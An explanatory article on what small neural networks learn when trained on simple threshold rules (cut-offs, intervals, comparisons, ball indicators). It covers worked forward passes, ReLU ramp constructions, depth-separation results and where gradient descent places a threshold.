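# What small neural networks learn for simple threshold functions, compared with the intended rule

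## Threshold functions, small networks and the ways a learned rule can differ

A threshold function is a rule that outputs 1 when some quantity reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise. An exam with a pass mark of 50 follows such a rule. The quantity may be a single number, a weighted sum of several numbers, a count or a length. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of labelled examples. Threshold functions are among the simplest rules a network can learn. The intended rule is the function the experimenter used to label the examples. The learned rule is the yes-or-no answer the trained network gives on every possible input, including inputs not seen in training.

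An indicator function is 1 on a chosen set and 0 outside it. Every threshold function is therefore the indicator function of the set on which its quantity reaches the cut-off. Four rules of these kinds serve as the main examples:

- A cut-off on one number: output 1 if x ≥ 3.
- An interval: output 1 if 1 ≤ x ≤ 2. As x grows the answer goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so no single cut-off on x reproduces it.
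- A comparison: given x₁ and x₂, output 1 if the second number is larger than the first. This is a threshold at zero on the difference x₂ − x₁.
- A length: output 1 if the vector (x₁, x₂) is at least as long as r, that is, if √(x₁² + x₂²) ≥ r. The inputs with answer 0 fill a disc, or a ball in higher dimensions.

What happens exactly at the cut-off is a matter of convention, and for inputs that vary continuously an exact tie has probability zero.

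Much of the mathematical literature uses "threshold function" only when the quantity is a weighted sum. *Geometric Theory of Ising Machines* (2025) defines it as f(x) = sgn(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where inputs and outputs are −1 or +1 and sgn takes the sign. A rule has this form exactly when a hyperplane (a straight line in the plane, a flat surface in higher dimensions) separates the inputs with answer +1 from those with answer −1. AND, which is true when both of two inputs are true, has this form, but XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is true, does not, because its two true cases sit at opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates them from the other two. Comparing two numbers is a linear threshold function. The length rule is not, because its boundary is a circle, but it would become one if the experimenter supplied the squares x₁² and x₂² as inputs.

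A linear threshold function on inputs of −1 and +1 can always be written with whole-number weights, but *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) treats how large those weights must be as a hard question. An upper bound of 2^O(n log n) for n inputs, a number whose digit count grows roughly like n log n, has been known since at least 1961.

### Units, logits and decision boundaries

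The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias: z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. It then applies a fixed activation function to z. In the oldest version, due to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, this function is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe such a unit as one that "fires" when the weighted sum passes −b, so the bias is the cut-off with its sign reversed. A single step unit is therefore a linear threshold function. For example, a unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 computes AND on inputs of 0 and 1, because z is 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and at most −0.5 otherwise.

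A step is easy to write by hand but hard to train, because gradient descent, the usual training method, relies on how the error responds to a tiny change in each weight. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that with a step, the error either does not respond or jumps abruptly. Trainable networks therefore use other activations. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

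The units in a hidden layer read the raw inputs, and an output unit combines their results. The output unit's weighted sum, before any sigmoid, is the logit. A positive logit means yes and a negative one means no. The sigmoid turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability of yes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the logit is zero and the answer switches. Without an activation function in the hidden layer, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

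### A forward pass with numbers

A forward pass is the calculation that takes an input to an output. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output unit. It has nine adjustable numbers: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, two weights and a bias at the output. Suppose that the intended rule is the comparison "is x₂ larger than x₁?" and that training has stopped at these invented values, with both hidden biases at zero:

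h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

logit = 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

For the input (1, 3), the first hidden unit gives ReLU(2) = 2 and the other gives ReLU(−2) = 0. The logit is 4 − 0 − 0.5 = 3.5, and its sigmoid is 0.971, so the network's answer is yes, which is correct and confident. The table adds two more inputs, and its last column shows the loss, a penalty explained below.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Logit | Sigmoid | Network's answer | Intended answer | Loss |
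|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.971 | 1 | 1 | 0.030 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | 2 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0 | 1 | 0.744 |

The last row is an error that follows from the network's weights. For any number d, ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d) = d, so the network reduces to logit = 2(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5. Its decision boundary is x₂ − x₁ = 0.25, whereas the intended boundary is x₂ − x₁ = 0. The network is wrong when x₂ exceeds x₁ by less than 0.25, and right everywhere else.

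### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights. The common choice for yes-or-no labels is the cross-entropy loss. If the label is t (1 or 0) and the sigmoid output is p, the loss on that example is −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p). When the label is 1, this is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the loss is never zero, even on examples the network gets right.

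Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number and moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate. For a sigmoid output with cross-entropy loss, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the slope for a weight as the output minus the label, (p − t), times the input that the weight multiplies. In the third row of the table, p − t is 0.475 − 1 = −0.525. With the hidden layer fixed and a learning rate of 0.5, the output bias rises from −0.5 to about −0.238, and the weight on h₁, whose input was 0.2, rises from 2 to about 2.05. The weight on h₂ does not change because h₂ was zero. The logit for (1, 1.2) becomes about 0.17, so the answer changes to yes, and the boundary moves from x₂ − x₁ = 0.25 to about 0.12. Ordinary training adjusts all nine numbers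 together, averages over many examples and repeats the step thousands of times.

Training does not always succeed. Hanada trained a network of this shape on the four cases of XOR, using a squared-error loss and 100,000 steps from random starting weights, and got a good result only about once in three or four attempts. Suitable weights exist for that task, but training often failed to find them. A known hazard with ReLU units is what Petersen and Zech call a dead neuron, a unit that outputs zero on every input and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Where training does succeed, many different settings of the weights fit the same examples, and the training method is more likely to reach some than others.

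### Four ways in which the learned rule can differ

Disagreement between the learned and intended rules can be measured in two ways. The average error is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the rules disagree. The worst-case error is a yes-or-no measure of whether they disagree on any allowed input, however rare. For the nine-number network before its training step, suppose that both inputs come independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their difference then falls between 0 and 0.25 about 7 per cent of the time, so the average error is about 7 per cent. The worst-case error is "yes", and it would still be "yes" if the strip were a thousand times thinner.

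The most visible way a learned rule can differ from the intended one is a displaced or bent boundary. For example, a network trained on the rule x ≥ 3 might switch at 3.1. A boundary bends when the network builds it from the wrong shapes. In an example in *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), three hidden units each have a straight boundary, and these supply the segments of one piecewise linear boundary. ReLU networks also have boundaries made of flat pieces, so a finite ReLU network with inputs x₁ and x₂ can at best replace the circle of the length rule with a polygon.

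A high average accuracy can hide rare errors. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center, includes a ten-parameter network that reports which of two numbers is the second-largest and is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs. A test on 1,000 random pairs would show no mistakes about 93 per cent of the time. The errors come from a very slightly displaced boundary, so the same fault can be classed as a displacement, based on where the learned and intended rules differ, and as a rare error, based on how likely a random test is to detect it.

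A network may also give wrong answers on inputs that training left out. Suppose that every training pair for the comparison has 1 as its first number. A network whose logit depends only on whether x₂ exceeds 1 then fits all the examples, yet it wrongly answers yes to (5, 3). More test pairs from the same source will not expose the fault, since they too begin with 1. Hanada gives a similar example with photographs, in which a network may learn the misleading pattern "snow means dog" if pictures of huskies tend to have snow behind them. An average error is therefore informative only together with the distribution on which it was measured. The standard theory that Petersen and Zech set out assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is false when test examples come from a region that training left out.

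Finally, a network can give the right answers through a different computation. If the output bias in the worked example were 0, the network would compare any two numbers correctly using two ReLU units, while a single unit with weights −1 and 1 would do so without a hidden layer. Some of these differences are trivial. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight changes the parameters but not the function.

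Differences in how a network computes its answers are harder to dismiss. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a small network on XOR and tested which of two candidate algorithms it carries out. They searched for ways to map the steps of each algorithm to activity inside the network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Neither correct answers nor a perfect match with internal activity was enough to determine how the network computes XOR.

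Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that turn pixel positions into the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient training. Their internal structures differ greatly, and the gradient-trained network splits what could be a single regularity into disconnected pieces. This kind of difference doesn't affect the learned rule as long as the network gives the right answer for every allowed input. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that it does harm where training data are sparse or when learning continues.

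### Why such small cases, and how far they reach

With a threshold function, the correct answer is known for every input, including inputs far outside the training data and arbitrarily close to the boundary. For most practical tasks, nobody can write the intended rule down. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and no one has a formula that turns such a list into "cat" or "dog", so the experimenter can check answers only for the photographs that have labels. Small networks are also easier to understand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in deep learning, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. A network of nine or ten numbers avoids much of that complexity. As in the worked example, one can sometimes reduce the weights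 to a formula and subtract the intended rule from it. Kumar and colleagues chose their picture-drawing networks for a similar reason. Those networks take only pixel positions as input, so a single image shows the network's behaviour on all of them, and each hidden unit has its own image.

Simon and colleagues compare such pared-down settings to the hydrogen atom in physics, a case simple enough to solve that suggests what to look for in larger systems. But a result from a ten-parameter network may not hold in larger ones, and checking quickly gets harder as networks grow. ARC's researchers consider their ten-parameter network fully understood and a 32-parameter one more or less so, but they have so far been unable to understand a 432-parameter network trained on the same kind of task. One reason is that they analyzed the smallest network one linear region at a time, and the number of such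 regions can grow exponentially with depth. A linear region is a part of the input space on which the network computes a single linear formula. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes scale as arguably the biggest barrier in its field, since the most detailed analyses of network internals concern toy models of a few layers.

Conversely, Simon and colleagues expect the laws they hope to find for realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, because those laws describe the aggregate behaviour of very many units, and a network with two hidden units has too few.

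## How a few units represent a threshold or an indicator

A network matches an intended rule's yes-or-no answers if its logit has the right sign on every input. A stricter match also requires its raw output to equal the rule's value of 0 or 1. The sign is much easier to get right. For the rule x ≥ 3, a single linear unit with weight 1 and bias −3 gives the logit x − 3. If a logit of zero counts as yes, this hand-built network (one whose weights a person or program wrote) gives the correct answer for every number. However, its raw output is −3 at x = 0 and 97 at x = 100, where the rule's values are 0 and 1.

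The blog post *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* has a similar example for AND. A linear unit with two weights of 1/3 and no bias outputs 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 on the four possible inputs, and rounding at one half turns these into the correct answers 0, 0, 0 and 1. No linear unit can output the exact values, because an output of 0 on the first three inputs requires the bias and both weights to be zero, which makes the fourth output 0 too. With rounding, one linear unit is enough for 14 of the 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs, all except XOR and its opposite.

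The values matter when other units build on the output, and most theorems about what networks can represent measure the error in the values.

### Ramps and the cost of a sharp step

A ReLU network cannot reproduce a cut-off exactly when the input varies continuously, because its output is continuous while the rule jumps from 0 to 1. The outputs just below and just above the cut-off are almost equal, so on at least one side the network misses the intended value by about one half or more. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, use this step to show that the measure of error matters. No ReLU network comes close to the step when error is the largest gap between the two functions, but the approximation is easy when error is the squared gap averaged over a continuous distribution.

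Two ReLU units are enough for it. With a cut-off at t and a positive number k, the function

ReLU(k(x − t) + 1/2) − ReLU(k(x − t) − 1/2)

is a ramp. When x is below t − 1/(2k), both units output zero. Between t − 1/(2k) and t + 1/(2k) only the first unit is active, and the output climbs in a straight line with slope k. Above that, both units are active, their slopes cancel and the output stays at 1. The ramp is therefore 1/k wide and passes through 1/2 exactly at t.

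The output differs from the threshold function only on the ramp. At a distance u above the cut-off, the output is 1/2 + ku instead of 1, so the gap is 1/2 − ku. The gap is the same at a distance u below. If the inputs have a uniform density of 1 around the cut-off, the squared error is twice the integral of (1/2 − ku)² from u = 0 to 1/(2k), which is 1/(12k). At k = 100 this is about 0.0008.

Sharper steps need larger weights. In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v changes the slope of the output by |w|v at its kink. The ramp's slope goes from 0 up to k and back to 0, a total change of 2k, so the products |wv| must add up to at least 2k however many units the network has. Since w² + v² is at least 2|wv|, the squares of all the weights must add up to at least 4k. The ramp reaches this minimum if each weight has size √k. *How do infinite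 width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) uses a minimum of this kind, leaving out biases, to measure how large the weights must be to represent a function.

| Slope k | Width of ramp | Squared error | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00083 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000083 | 4,000 |

The error times the cost is always 1/3, so making the error ten times smaller makes the cost ten times larger, and an exact step would have infinite cost. Subtracting 1/2 from the ramp gives a logit that crosses zero exactly at t for any k, so its sign, and therefore the answer, is the same for gentle and steep ramps.

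A single sigmoid unit, σ(k(x − t)), approximates the same threshold. Its squared error under the same density is (2 ln 2 − 1)/k, or about 0.39/k. Its slope at the cut-off is k/4, so k must be 400 to match the ramp's slope of 100. The error is then about 0.00097, slightly more than the ramp's, because the sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

### Intervals

The interval rule 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 switches twice, so one linear unit cannot represent it. One hidden ReLU unit is not enough either, because its output either never falls or never rises as x grows, and the logit crosses zero at most once. Two ReLU units give the right sign everywhere. For an interval with centre c and half-width r, take

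logit = r − ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x).

At most one of the two ReLUs is active at a time, and their sum is the distance from x to c. The logit is r minus this distance, so it is positive inside the interval, zero at its ends and negative outside. With c = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the logit is 0.2 at x = 1.2 and −0.3 at x = 2.3.

Reproducing the values takes two ramps, one going up at the left end a and one going down at the right end b, and hence four ReLUs:

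ReLU(k(x − a) + 1/2) − ReLU(k(x − a) − 1/2) − ReLU(k(x − b) + 1/2) + ReLU(k(x − b) − 1/2).

The graph is a trapezium. As long as the ramps do not overlap, the squared error is twice that of a single step, 1/(6k).

The extra units help when a larger network combines several intervals. Suppose the answer should be yes on [1, 2] and on [4, 5]. Adding the two trapeziums gives almost the right values everywhere, but adding the two-ReLU logits gives the wrong answer at x = 1.5. The first logit there is 0.5 and the second is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the total is −2, although the answer should be yes.

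*A Unified DeepONet Framework for Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) uses the trapezium in this way to approximate functions that are constant on each of many small cubes. Both ramps lie inside the interval, so the output is exactly 0 outside it and neighbouring pieces do not overlap. This placement increases the error, because a ramp of width 1/k that starts at the cut-off has a squared error of 1/(3k), four times that of a centred ramp. For a cube, the method multiplies together one trapezium per coordinate. ReLU units cannot multiply exactly, so another ReLU network approximates the product.

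### Counts

The rule "at least m of n" holds when S, the number of 1s among n yes-or-no inputs, is at least m. One unit with all weights equal to 1 and a bias of 1/2 − m represents this rule by the sign of S + 1/2 − m. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the name "threshold function" only for these counting rules, which include OR (m = 1), AND (m = n) and the majority rule. There are n + 2 of them on n inputs, including the two constant functions.

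Unequal weights let a unit compute many more functions, and no formula for their number is known. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) proves bounds on this number for any number of inputs and measures a unit's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. With two inputs, a unit can compute 14 functions, so its capacity is about 3.8 bits.

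Methods that ignore the count need far more than a single unit. The university course chapter *Building Logic from Neurons* describes a general recipe that turns any table of answers into a network of step units, with one unit for each row whose answer is 1. For the majority of three inputs, its program builds 11 units, although one is enough. With 20 inputs, the recipe can require more than a million.

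No single unit can represent "exactly m of n" for any m from 1 to n − 1. The smallest case is XOR ("exactly one of two"), which is not a linear threshold function. Every larger case contains XOR, because fixing m − 1 of the inputs at 1 and all but two of the others at 0 leaves XOR on the remaining two.

Two hidden step units are enough to detect S = m. One outputs 1 when S ≥ m, the other when S ≥ m + 1, and the first minus the second is 1 only when S = m. For XOR, the two units compute OR and AND. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) extends this pattern to parity, the rule that S is odd, with one step unit for each possible cut-off and an output that alternately adds and subtracts them. For parity, about as many units as inputs are therefore enough, whereas constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomially many gates.

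Two ReLU hidden units can also represent "exactly m of n", which is an interval rule on S, because the logit 1/2 − ReLU(S − m) − ReLU(m − S) is positive only at S = m. Although ReLU networks are continuous, they can also output a threshold's exact values, because S takes only whole numbers. ReLU(S − m + 1) − ReLU(S − m) rises with slope 1 between m − 1 and m, where there are no inputs, so it is exactly 0 for counts below m and exactly 1 for all others, without large weights.

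### Half-planes and polygons

A linear unit's positive region is a half-plane for two inputs and a halfspace for more. Replacing x − t in the ramp formula with the unit's weighted sum gives a ramp across the boundary.

A convex polygon is an intersection of half-planes, one per side. A network of step units uses one hidden unit for each side and an output unit that requires all of them to be 1. ReLU units can penalise each violated side instead. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), take

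logit = −ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The logit is zero on the triangle and negative outside it, so the answers are exact if zero counts as yes. But the solution is fragile, because lowering the output bias even slightly turns every yes into a no.

ReLU units can also produce a boundary with more sides than there are units. The logit ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 is negative exactly when x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ < 1, so two ReLUs draw a boundary with three straight pieces. A step network needs three hidden units to match it. Because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z, a sum of ReLUs equals the largest total that any subset of their weighted sums can give. With n units, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets can contribute a piece of the boundary.

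In *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, Pan and Srikumar (2016) studied networks with one hidden layer of n ReLUs, where n is at least 2, the outgoing weights all have the same sign, and there are at least n inputs. They proved that a step network with 2ⁿ − 1 hidden units can always reproduce such a network's answers, and that for some of these networks no smaller step network can. For example, replacing ten ReLUs can require 1,023 step units.

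The advantage does not hold for every rule. Pan and Srikumar also give examples of step networks with n hidden units that no ReLU network with one hidden layer and fewer than n units can match. Replacing each step with a steep ramp gives a ReLU network with 2n units that approximates any n-unit step network to any desired accuracy. A ReLU network therefore needs at most twice as many units as a step network, and for some rules it needs exponentially fewer.

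### Balls and the value of depth

A finite ReLU network cannot reproduce the curved boundary of the length rule exactly, but one hidden layer can get the sign right on nearly all inputs. The squared length in d dimensions is the sum x₁² + … + x_d². Each term depends on only one input, so the layer can approximate each square separately with a function q, made of straight segments that meet the curve at multiples of h. The logit for "length at most r" is then r² − q(x₁) − … − q(x_d). Each segment lies above the curve by at most h²/4, except that the last segment continues unchanged beyond r. The answer is wrong only in a thin shell just inside the ball of radius r, where the squared length is between r² − dh²/4 and r².

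For example, with 100 dimensions, r = 1 and h = 0.02, each coordinate needs 100 ReLUs, or 10,000 in all. The shell contains only inputs with lengths between 0.995 and 1. If input lengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the network is wrong on at most 0.25 per cent of inputs.

The obvious way to reproduce the values 0 and 1 is to add a second hidden layer that applies a ramp to the approximate squared length. Safran and Shamir proved that such a network reaches a squared error of δ with a width (the number of units in the largest layer) of order d²/δ. In high dimensions, a network with one hidden layer and a linear output often cannot do as well.

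Eldan and Shamir gave the first exponential gap of this kind. They constructed a probability distribution and a function that depends almost entirely on the length of the input and oscillates as the length grows. A network with two hidden layers and width polynomial in the input dimension d computes the function. With one hidden layer, the squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with d. The result holds for weights of any size and for essentially all standard activations.

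A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to approximate some fast-oscillating functions of the input vector's length. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves. A hidden unit's output changes only along the direction of its weight vector, so all its waves point along one line. Weighting the inputs by their probability distribution thickens this line into a tube. In high dimensions, a tube covers an exponentially small share of a large sphere, while the target function has waves in every direction. Each unit contributes only one tube, so covering all these directions takes exponentially many units.

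Safran and Shamir showed that the gap also holds for the indicator of a ball. Eldan and Shamir's function is a sum of about d² thin shells with plus and minus signs, and each shell is the difference of two balls. If one hidden layer could approximate every ball very accurately, adding up the approximations would approximate this function, which Eldan and Shamir had proved impossible. Since the errors of about d² approximations add up, the argument excludes only squared errors below roughly 1/d⁴. In 100 dimensions, this is about one in a hundred million, up to an unknown constant.

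In 2016 Safran and Shamir also trained networks to learn the indicator of a ball in 100 dimensions, using 500,000 examples. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units had a clearly lower error than networks with one hidden layer of up to 800 units, although the largest of these had about eight times as many parameters. All the networks had linear outputs, and the comparison measured the error in those outputs, so it does not show how often the yes-or-no answers differed.

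Later work indicates how much of the gap comes from having to match the indicator's values. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) kept one hidden layer of smooth, sigmoid-like units and clipped the output to the range from 0 to 1. With clipping, a network of polynomial width can approximate the ball to any accuracy, under distributions for which the unclipped network needs exponential width. Reading a yes-or-no answer from a logit is an even cruder form of clipping. With a cut-off at 1/2, the output is off by at least 1/2 whenever the answer is wrong, so the share of wrong answers is at most four times the mean squared error.

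A diamond shows the same contrast with exact formulas. The logit 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d| has the right sign everywhere and needs one hidden layer of 2d ReLUs. Setting its negative values to zero gives a pyramid, which two hidden layers can represent exactly. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) shows that, in several dimensions, no network with one hidden layer and a finite sum of squared weights can represent the pyramid exactly, even with unlimited units.

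For a decade, exponential gaps between fixed depths were known only for one hidden layer versus two. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) extended them to every depth. For each j, a network with j + 1 hidden layers and width of order d⁴ can approximate some function on which any network with j hidden layers has a squared error of at least 1/24, unless its width exceeds 2^d/(2dj). These functions are not indicators of balls, and all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling can bring the inputs closer, but it makes the function exponentially steep.

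The choice of distribution matters for one hidden layer too. Safran cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread uniformly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate to any fixed accuracy every function whose steepness stays bounded as the dimension grows. The depth results therefore do not imply that a shallow network will do badly on a ball in a typical experiment.

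### Sets with smooth boundaries

The ramp also works along a curved boundary. Suppose the answer is yes when the last coordinate exceeds some smooth function g of the others. A network can approximate g and then apply a ramp to the last coordinate minus that approximation. The errors stay in a thin layer around the boundary, so the network's size depends on how hard g is to approximate.

Kinn and Petersen (2026), in *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures*, extend this construction to sets that can be cut into a limited number of pieces with such boundaries. If the boundary functions have s bounded derivatives and there are n inputs, reaching a squared error of η takes on the order of η^(−(n−1)/s) non-zero weights. The depth does not depend on η, and the largest weight grows at most like a power of 1/η. With two inputs and s = 2, reducing the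 error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many weights. With 11 inputs and the same smoothness, halving the error takes about 32 times as many.

The theorem requires each boundary function to extend smoothly beyond its piece. As stated, it does not cover the disc, because the disc's boundary is vertical at its leftmost and rightmost points.

Kinn and Petersen also bound the number of examples needed. With N uniformly drawn examples and correct labels, the expected share of wrong answers falls roughly as N^(−s/(s+n−1)). In the plane with s = 2, this is N^(−2/3), so a thousand times more data cuts the error by a factor of about 100. Waida and Kanamori (2025), in *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification*, obtained the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that sees only whether two inputs are related, not their individual labels. Their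 result matches this rate under the most favourable noise condition.

### From suitable weights to trained ones

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent reaches them. Kinn and Petersen's bound on examples applies to the network that fits the data best among all networks of a given size, but it does not show how to find that network. Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent learns the ball, but they hold the hidden layer fixed at random values and train only the output weights. Their theorem also requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, about 2 × 10¹⁶. They did not try to reduce this constant, so the result establishes polynomial growth but not a usable network size.

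Pan and Srikumar compared ReLUs with nearly step-shaped units in 2016 by labelling examples with random ReLU networks and training other networks on them. ReLU networks the same size as the original ones learned the rules with low error. When the original had three ReLUs, networks with eight nearly step-shaped units still made many mistakes, although they had enough units to represent the rule. Their error on the training examples was about as high, so training had failed to fit the data.

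## Where training places a single threshold

A finite set of examples does not determine a cut-off exactly. Suppose an experimenter draws n numbers uniformly from [0, 1] and labels them with a cut-off t well inside that interval. Every threshold between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest example labelled 1 fits the data perfectly.

The chance that no example falls within a distance u above the cut-off is (1 − u)ⁿ. Integrating this over u gives the average distance to the nearest example above, which is about 1/(n + 1), or roughly 1/n. The distance below has the same average, so the gap around the cut-off averages about 2/n. This is twice the usual spacing between neighbouring examples, because a fixed point is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one.

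If the nearest examples lie at distances A below and B above the cut-off, the midpoint between them misses the cut-off by |B − A|/2. For large n, A and B behave like independent exponential variables with mean 1/n. Exponential variables are memoryless, meaning that if one exceeds a given value, the excess still averages 1/n. The larger of A and B therefore exceeds the smaller by 1/n on average, so the midpoint misses the cut-off by 1/(2n) on average.

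With 100 examples, the gap between the closest examples of the two classes averages 0.02. A threshold at the midpoint of the gap is off by 0.005 on average, which gives an average error of 0.5 per cent on uniform inputs. A threshold at either end would be off by 0.01 on average, about twice as much. The training method determines where in the gap the threshold falls.

### The maximum-margin limit

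A linear unit with logit wx + b has its threshold at −b/w. Once it classifies every example correctly, doubling w and b lowers the cross-entropy loss without moving the threshold. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing, and only their direction affects the answers.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear unit without a bias, trained by gradient descent with a small fixed learning rate on data that some such unit can classify perfectly. They showed that, from any starting point, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the shortest weight vector w for which y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example x, where the label y is −1 or +1. Its direction keeps the nearest example as far as possible from the boundary.

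The reason is the tail of the loss, where a correctly classified example with a logit of size m pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). If two such examples have logits of size 10 and 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times harder. If the weights double, the ratio rises to almost 500 million. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine how the weights change.

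The direction converges very slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the current direction and its limit is of order 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

The limit also depends on the loss and the optimiser. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, had not reached the maximum margin after two million passes through a small dataset. For plain gradient descent, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin result to explain generalisation, since standard bounds guarantee a low average error for linear rules with a large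 margin.

### A bias trained like any other weight

The theorem covers a unit with a bias if we treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. But the quantity to minimise is then w² + b², so the threshold can end up far from the midpoint.

Take a negative example at −1 and a positive example at 9. The constraints are:

- negative example at −1: −(−w + b) ≥ 1, which is w − b ≥ 1
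- positive example at 9: 9w + b ≥ 1

Since (w − b)² is at most 2(w² + b²), w² + b² must be at least 1/2 to satisfy the first constraint. Only w = 1/2 and b = −1/2 reach that minimum, and they also satisfy the second constraint, with 9w + b = 4. The threshold, −b/w, is therefore at 1. The smallest values that satisfy both constraints and put the threshold at the midpoint, 4, are w = 0.2 and b = −0.8. They give the smallest possible w², but their w² + b² is 0.68, which is above the minimum of 1/2.

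Here only the negative example is a support vector. If it stays at −1 and the positive example moves, the threshold tends to the midpoint between them as long as the positive example is at 3 or below. If the positive example is beyond 3, the threshold tends to 1, however far away that example is. The limit also depends on the choice of origin. If the experimenter first subtracts 4 from every input, the original examples move to −5 and 5, and the threshold tends to 0, which is 4 on the old scale.

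When all inputs are positive or zero, both constraints hold with equality at the optimum, so the limit is the midpoint. For the uniform examples on [0, 1], gradient descent therefore reaches the average miss of 1/(2n) if it runs forever.

### Stopping early

Real training runs stop before the threshold reaches its limit. In the example with inputs −1 and 9, suppose training starts from w = b = 0 with very small steps, and measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps. At first the two examples' gradients for the bias cancel, so the threshold starts at 0. The positive example soon has a large logit and contributes almost nothing to the gradient, after which w and −b grow by nearly equal amounts. The threshold is at about 0.86 at time 100, 0.92 at time 10,000 and 0.95 at time 1,000,000. At time 100 the direction of (w, b) is only about 4 degrees from its limit, but the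 threshold is still 0.14 below its limit of 1.

Crowded data further delay the threshold's approach to the midpoint between the nearest examples on either side of the cut-off. Suppose there are 100 examples drawn uniformly from [0, 1], with a cut-off at 0.5, a learning rate of 1 and a loss averaged over the examples. For a large weight w, the loss is about π²/(6w), and gradient descent gives w³ ≈ 4t after t steps. After 2,000 steps, w is about 20, and the sigmoid is still so gentle that about ten examples lie within 1/w of the cut-off and jointly determine the threshold. The threshold then misses the cut-off by about 0.011 on average, twice as much as the midpoint does. The nearest examples reach logits of about 1 in size only when w is near 100, after roughly 250,000 steps, and the slow approach to the midpoint begins then.

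Rough agreement with the limit can come much sooner. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proved this for a linear unit and small steps. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the best achievable margin is γ, the weights quickly reach a direction whose cosine with the maximum-margin direction is about γ, or √γ for favourable datasets. This guarantee is weak, since even a cosine of √γ allows an angle of about 72 degrees when γ = 0.1. The alignment in Bao's simulations was better than the theorem guarantees, and no one has yet explained why.

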